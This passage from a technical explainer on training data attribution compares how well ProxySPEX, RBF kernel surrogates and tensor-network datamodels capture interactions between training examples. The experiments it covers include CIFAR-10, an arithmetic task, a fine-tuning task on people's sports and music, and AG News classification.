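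ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree tests whether one input is in the subset, then tests another input that depends on the result, and eventually outputs a number. The fitting procedure chooses each test by how much it immediately reduces the error, so it finds an interacting pair most easily when at least one of the two inputs also affects the output on its own.

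The Fourier coefficients of a finished tree follow exactly from its branches. If a tree asks about example i, write f_in and f_out for the functions on its two branches. At p = 0.5 the whole tree is

f = (f_in + f_out)/2 + φ_i × (f_in − f_out)/2

For two examples that have an effect only together, f_out is 0 and f_in is 0.5 + 0.5 φ_2. The formula gives 0.25 for all four coefficients, matching the direct calculation. ProxySPEX applies this rule from the ends of each tree back to its first question, sums the coefficients across trees, and keeps the largest.

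On masked inputs, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations and explained the outputs roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than lasso. It did poorly in a simulation without hierarchy, where the function consisted of ten random five-input interactions and no smaller terms. It would fail on the parity function for the same reason.

**Pairs of CIFAR-10 images.** Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the 300,000 half-density runs published by Ilyas and colleagues. They analysed 60 test images, six from each class, with the margin as the output. Their tests on prompts used at least five times as many evaluations per input, after allowing for the logarithmic growth.

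They looked for two kinds of interaction between training images, synergistic and redundant. Training images with the same label as the test image normally raise its margin, and images with other labels normally lower it. A pair is synergistic if its interaction strengthens this usual effect and redundant if the interaction weakens the effect. The strongest redundant pairs were images that closely resembled each other, like the two cats in the toy table. The synergistic pairs included images from different classes that seemed to help define the boundary between those classes.

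These pairs look plausible, but Butler and colleagues don't report whether the interactions improved predictions over lasso on held-out CIFAR-10 subsets. They also ranked the pairs by Möbius coefficients, which describe training on the two images alone rather than among 25,000 others. A pair's Möbius coefficient combines its Fourier coefficient with those of every larger set containing the pair. This probably explains a case they mention, in which two redundant bird images appeared as the top synergistic pair for a frog because of strong higher-order interactions.

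**Low degree without assumed sparsity.** A 2022 theorem by Alexandros Eskenazis and Paata Ivanisvili shows that sparsity can follow from other properties. Suppose f always lies between −1 and 1 and has no coefficients above degree d. For a fixed d and target error, the number of random half-density subsets needed to learn f grows no faster than in proportion to log N, because a bounded function can't have many large coefficients. At degree 1, for instance, some subset makes all the single-example terms positive, so the absolute values of their coefficients add up to at most 1, and fewer than ten of them can exceed 0.1.

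The full bound on the number of runs is the product of log N, 1/ε^(d+1), where ε is the allowed mean squared error, and a factor that grows faster than exponentially with d. To apply it to margins, we have to rescale them to lie between −1 and 1. If they reach 10 in absolute value and have a variance of 1, their rescaled variance is 0.01. Explaining 90 per cent of that variance means setting ε to 0.001, which makes 1/ε³ a billion for pairs (d = 2). Fewer runs than the bound requires may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 300,000 are.

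### If similar subsets give similar outputs

Another approach is to assume that f is smooth, so that training on two similar subsets gives similar outputs. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, predict the output for a new subset from its similarity to every observed one. They measure similarity with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel

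k(x, x′) = e^(−γD)

where D is the number of examples whose status differs between the two subsets and γ sets how quickly similarity fades. The prediction is a weighted sum of the new subset's similarities to the observed subsets, and ridge regression finds the weights.

Harmonic analysis shows what this assumes about interactions. At p = 0.5 the kernel equals a constant times

Σ_S r^|S| φ_S(x) φ_S(x′), with r = (1 − e^(−γ)) / (1 + e^(−γ))

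The method therefore allows every interaction, but it multiplies the penalty on a squared Fourier coefficient by 1/r for each additional example in the set. With γ = 0.1, r is about 0.05, so the penalty is 20 times larger for a pair than for a single example, and 400 times larger for a triple.

The kernel can use similarity only if some observed subsets are closer to the new one than others. Two random half-density subsets of CIFAR-10 differ in about 25,000 images, with a standard deviation of only 112, so all the subsets are almost equally far apart. With 50 units instead of 50,000, the mean distance is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so distances vary much more relative to their mean. Zhang and colleagues apply the method mainly with whole training tasks or examples in a prompt as the units.

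They also derive how the weights of a linear datamodel relate to influence functions. Give each unit an importance weight, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, and let g_i be the slope of the output with respect to unit i's importance at the full training set. Influence functions estimate this slope. Let H_ij be the rate at which g_i changes with unit j's importance. If third-order effects are small and there are enough runs, the formula of Zhang and colleagues for the linear weights rearranges to

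θ_i ≈ g_i − (1 − p) × Σ H_ij − H_ii/2, summed over all j other than i

In the toy table, the first cat's slope at the full set is 0.5 and the only relevant second derivative is −1.5, between the two cats. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, the correct weight. Influence functions and datamodel weights agree when the second derivatives are close to zero. Otherwise, interactions make them differ, and the difference is larger at low densities. In a nearly linear classification problem, the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.96, and each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with leave-one-out retraining.

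To avoid training a model on every subset, Zhang and colleagues compute each example's output and gradient once, at the initial or pretrained network. They then approximate the network as linear in its parameters and solve a small regression for each subset. In four settings, the approximation's average error was between 0.4 and 2.4 per cent of the output. That is accurate for estimating outputs, but an interaction may also be only 1 or 2 per cent of the output, so the approximation could distort or miss it.

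They compared predictions with the results of actual evaluations on random subsets. The scores below are rank correlations, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Test | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| A quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Prompt examples, film-review sentiment | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Prompt examples, coin-flip puzzles | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
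| Ten robot-control tasks | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The kernel had the higher average in every test. Its gain was clearest in the coin-flip test, while its gains in the others were about as large as the variation between runs or smaller. The language model's parameters did not change in the two prompt tests, so those results concern interactions between examples in a prompt rather than in training.

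In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the kernel's residual error was 1.0, compared with 4.4 for a linear model. Linearity seems to depend partly on how a network is trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on the quadratic formula with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of its loss kept growing and the linear model's rank correlation fell to 0.01. Two training methods that limit curvature kept the correlation fairly steady.

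### If the output is a sum of a few products

If a model needs k separate facts to answer a question, its output (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) is

f = x_1 x_2 … x_k

This function has degree k, so a formula limited to pairs can't represent it once k exceeds 2. Yet the function is simple in another way, because it is a single product. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* builds its predictors from such products:

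(α_1 + β_1 x_1) × (α_2 + β_2 x_2) × … × (α_N + β_N x_N)

Example i is necessary if α_i = 0 and β_i = 1, and irrelevant if α_i = 1 and β_i = 0. The CP rank of f is the smallest number of these products that add up to f. CP is a standard decomposition of tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), and the tensor here contains all 2^N values of f. A query that needs k facts has rank one for any k, so the average accuracy over m such queries has rank at most m. A rank-R function takes 2NR numbers to describe, whereas a polynomial of degree k has about N^k/k! coefficients.

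Duplicates are almost as simple. If any one of k examples is enough, then

f = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) … (1 − x_k)

which has degree k and rank two. Rank isn't simply a looser version of degree, however. By the same paper's first theorem, a linear formula in which all N examples have positive weights has CP rank N. Two products can approximate it as closely as we like, but only with large terms that nearly cancel.

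The paper's second type of predictor, the tensor train, handles linear formulas more easily. It goes through the examples in a fixed order, updating a short list of r numbers. Each example has two r × r matrices, one for when it is in the training subset and one for when it is out, and the list is multiplied by the matrix that applies. Suppose a query needs several facts and each fact has several interchangeable sources. If the sources of each fact are next to each other in the order, two numbers are enough to record whether the earlier facts are covered and whether the current one is. If the sources of different facts are mixed together, the list has to track many unfinished facts at once, and r can double with each one.

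### Twenty-four groups and an arithmetic task

The main experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses a task built to contain both kinds of interaction. Each query gives a starting number and the arbitrary names of three steps, such as "+4", "+7" and "+3". A small transformer has to apply the steps in order, modulo 31. It must learn the size of each step from its training data, which comes in 24 groups. For each of ten sequences of steps, three groups contain examples of one step, three others contain examples of another, and background data that is always present contains examples of the remaining one. Groups that cover the same step contain identical examples of it.

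The researchers trained networks from scratch on random half-density subsets of the groups. The output was the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over all 31 starting numbers. They fitted several datamodels to the same runs and tested them on 256 other subsets. The normalised error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output, so always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

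If the output took one value when both steps were covered and another otherwise, then at p = 0.5 single groups would account for 40 per cent of the variance, pairs for 41 per cent, triples for 16 per cent and larger sets for 3 per cent. The table compares the measured errors with the lowest errors a fit of each degree could achieve under this assumption.

| Datamodel | Minimum error in this simplified case | Measured, 512 subsets | Measured, 1,024 subsets |
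|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Degree 2 | 0.19 | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Degree 3 | 0.03 | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| RBF kernel | 0 | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Sum of products (CP) | 0 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0 | 0.188 | 0.071 |

The linear datamodel is already close to its minimum error, so more runs would hardly help it. The degree-3 polynomial could in principle beat the tensor train's 0.071, but it has 2,325 coefficients to estimate from 1,024 runs. With 256 or 512 subsets, its error was higher than the degree-2 polynomial's. A higher degree never raises the minimum error, but estimating the extra coefficients can add more error than including them removes.

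The low-rank predictors did well partly because the task suits them. The tensor train also benefited from information that the linear, polynomial and kernel datamodels did not use, because one of the two orders it could choose from placed groups that teach the same step next to each other. But a sum of products doesn't depend on the order, and its error of 0.087 was nearly as low as the tensor train's. Not every low-rank predictor did well. A third tensor format, arranged as a tree, also used the grouping of the steps, but its error with 1,024 subsets was 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel's.

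**Removing all the sources of one step.** Starting from the full set of 24 groups, the researchers next removed all three that taught a given step and compared the actual change in log-probability with each datamodel's prediction. The root mean squared error was 1.395 for the tensor train, 1.939 for the sum of products, 2.100 for the RBF kernel, 2.125 for degree 2 and 2.741 for the linear datamodel. For scale, models trained on small sets in the same task scored about 11 lower when the set lacked a required step than when it was complete.

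A sparse version of the degree-3 polynomial had the largest error in this test, 6.292, although it had predicted random subsets better than both full polynomials in the table. A half-density subset typically contains about 12 groups, while these removals leave 21. Again, a good fit on random subsets did not guarantee a good prediction for a chosen removal. Removing only one group has almost no effect, because two others still teach the same step. For these single removals, the tensor train had an error of 0.559 and the linear datamodel 1.184.

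A similar task with 12 groups required three steps, each taught by two groups. The researchers ranked all 220 triples of groups by their estimated interaction and checked whether triples that covered all three steps came first. With 160 new training runs, the tensor train had an average precision of 0.762, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The degree-3 polynomial reached 0.318, though it was slightly ahead with 48 and 64 runs.

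Better estimates of the interactions did not lead to better choices of training data. When used to select the best set of four groups, the tensor train, the degree-3 polynomial and the RBF kernel all selected a set that covered every step, for every sequence. Selecting a good subset only requires a datamodel to rank the best subsets correctly.

### Fine-tuning and news classification

Ordinary datasets may not contain such strong interactions. In a more realistic test, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fine-tunes the language model Qwen2-7B on documents that associate people with sports and kinds of music. The documents include ten optional groups of four, and the 96 fine-tuning runs cover 88 different subsets. The paper measures R², the share of variance explained on held-out subsets.

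| Datamodel | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 ± 0.048 |
| Degree 2 | 0.565 ± 0.109 |
| Sum of five products, one fit | 0.668 ± 0.084 |
| Sum of five products, best of eight fits | 0.616 ± 0.133 |
| Average of fits with three to six products | 0.734 ± 0.061 |

The standard deviations are over 15 splits of the same runs, so they understate the uncertainty about a new set of fine-tunes. Fitting products is less stable than fitting a linear formula because the result depends on the starting values. Choosing the best of eight fits gave a lower average R² than a single fit, which suggests that part of the single fit's advantage was luck. Averaging several fits seems to reduce this instability. The degree-2 formula did no better than the linear one, although pairs of sport and music groups were supposed to interact.

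The results on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, were mixed. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 subsets of eight groups of training examples, and repeated this for three seeds and six sizes of adapter (the small set of added parameters that fine-tuning adjusts). This let them calculate the true Banzhaf and Shapley values. From 128 of the 256 subsets, the tensor train estimated the Banzhaf values with a median relative error of 0.163, compared with 0.170 for the linear datamodel. For Shapley values, the tensor train's error was 0.329 and the linear datamodel's was 0.356, but KernelSHAP, a method designed for Shapley values, had an error of 0.123. Across all numbers of observed subsets, polynomials and RBF kernels estimated the values better than the tensor methods at every adapter size.

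Another experiment on AG News used naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, with the data divided into ten groups. With 128 observed subsets, the normalised error was 0.522 for the linear datamodel, 0.131 for the RBF kernel and 0.041 for the tensor train. Interactions therefore mattered a great deal, but the RBF kernel achieved most of the improvement over the linear datamodel without assuming low rank. With 512 observed subsets, half of all possible subsets, the error was 0.044 for the polynomial and 0.041 for the tensor train.

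### Images, tasks and groups

These experiments differ enormously in what counts as one training example, and so in how many interactions there are to estimate.

| Experiment | Units | Pairs of units | Observed subsets | Subsets per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with ProxySPEX | 50,000 images | 1.25 billion | 300,000 | 0.0002 |
| Arithmetic task | 24 groups | 276 | 1,024 | 3.7 |
| Sport and music | 10 groups | 45 | 88 | 2.0 |
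| AG News with RoBERTa | 8 groups | 28 | 128 | 4.6 |

The measured gains from tensor methods come from experiments with several observed subsets for every pair, so we can't infer from them whether the same methods would work on 50,000 separate images. The largest test of tensor methods had 500 units, but these were candidate prompt examples, shown four at a time to a fixed language model. On grade-school mathematics problems with 800 fitting subsets, the root mean squared error was 0.285 for the linear datamodel, 0.276 for the tensor train and 0.265 for the RBF kernel.

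Grouping also hides interactions within a group, because its members enter and leave the training set together and any interactions among them become part of the group's own effect. A datamodel of 24 groups can show that one supplier's data is redundant when another's is present, which may be all a company needs to know before paying the suppliers. But it can't show which documents overlap, or which few photographs made a network mislabel a test image.

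How researchers form the groups also affects the strength of the interactions. In the arithmetic task, they deliberately gave some groups the same content and made others complementary. If we instead split CIFAR-10 at random into 24 groups of about 2,000 images, the groups would be nearly interchangeable, and their interactions would probably reflect little beyond diminishing returns from extra data. A formula based only on the number of groups present might then predict accuracy about as well as a tensor train.
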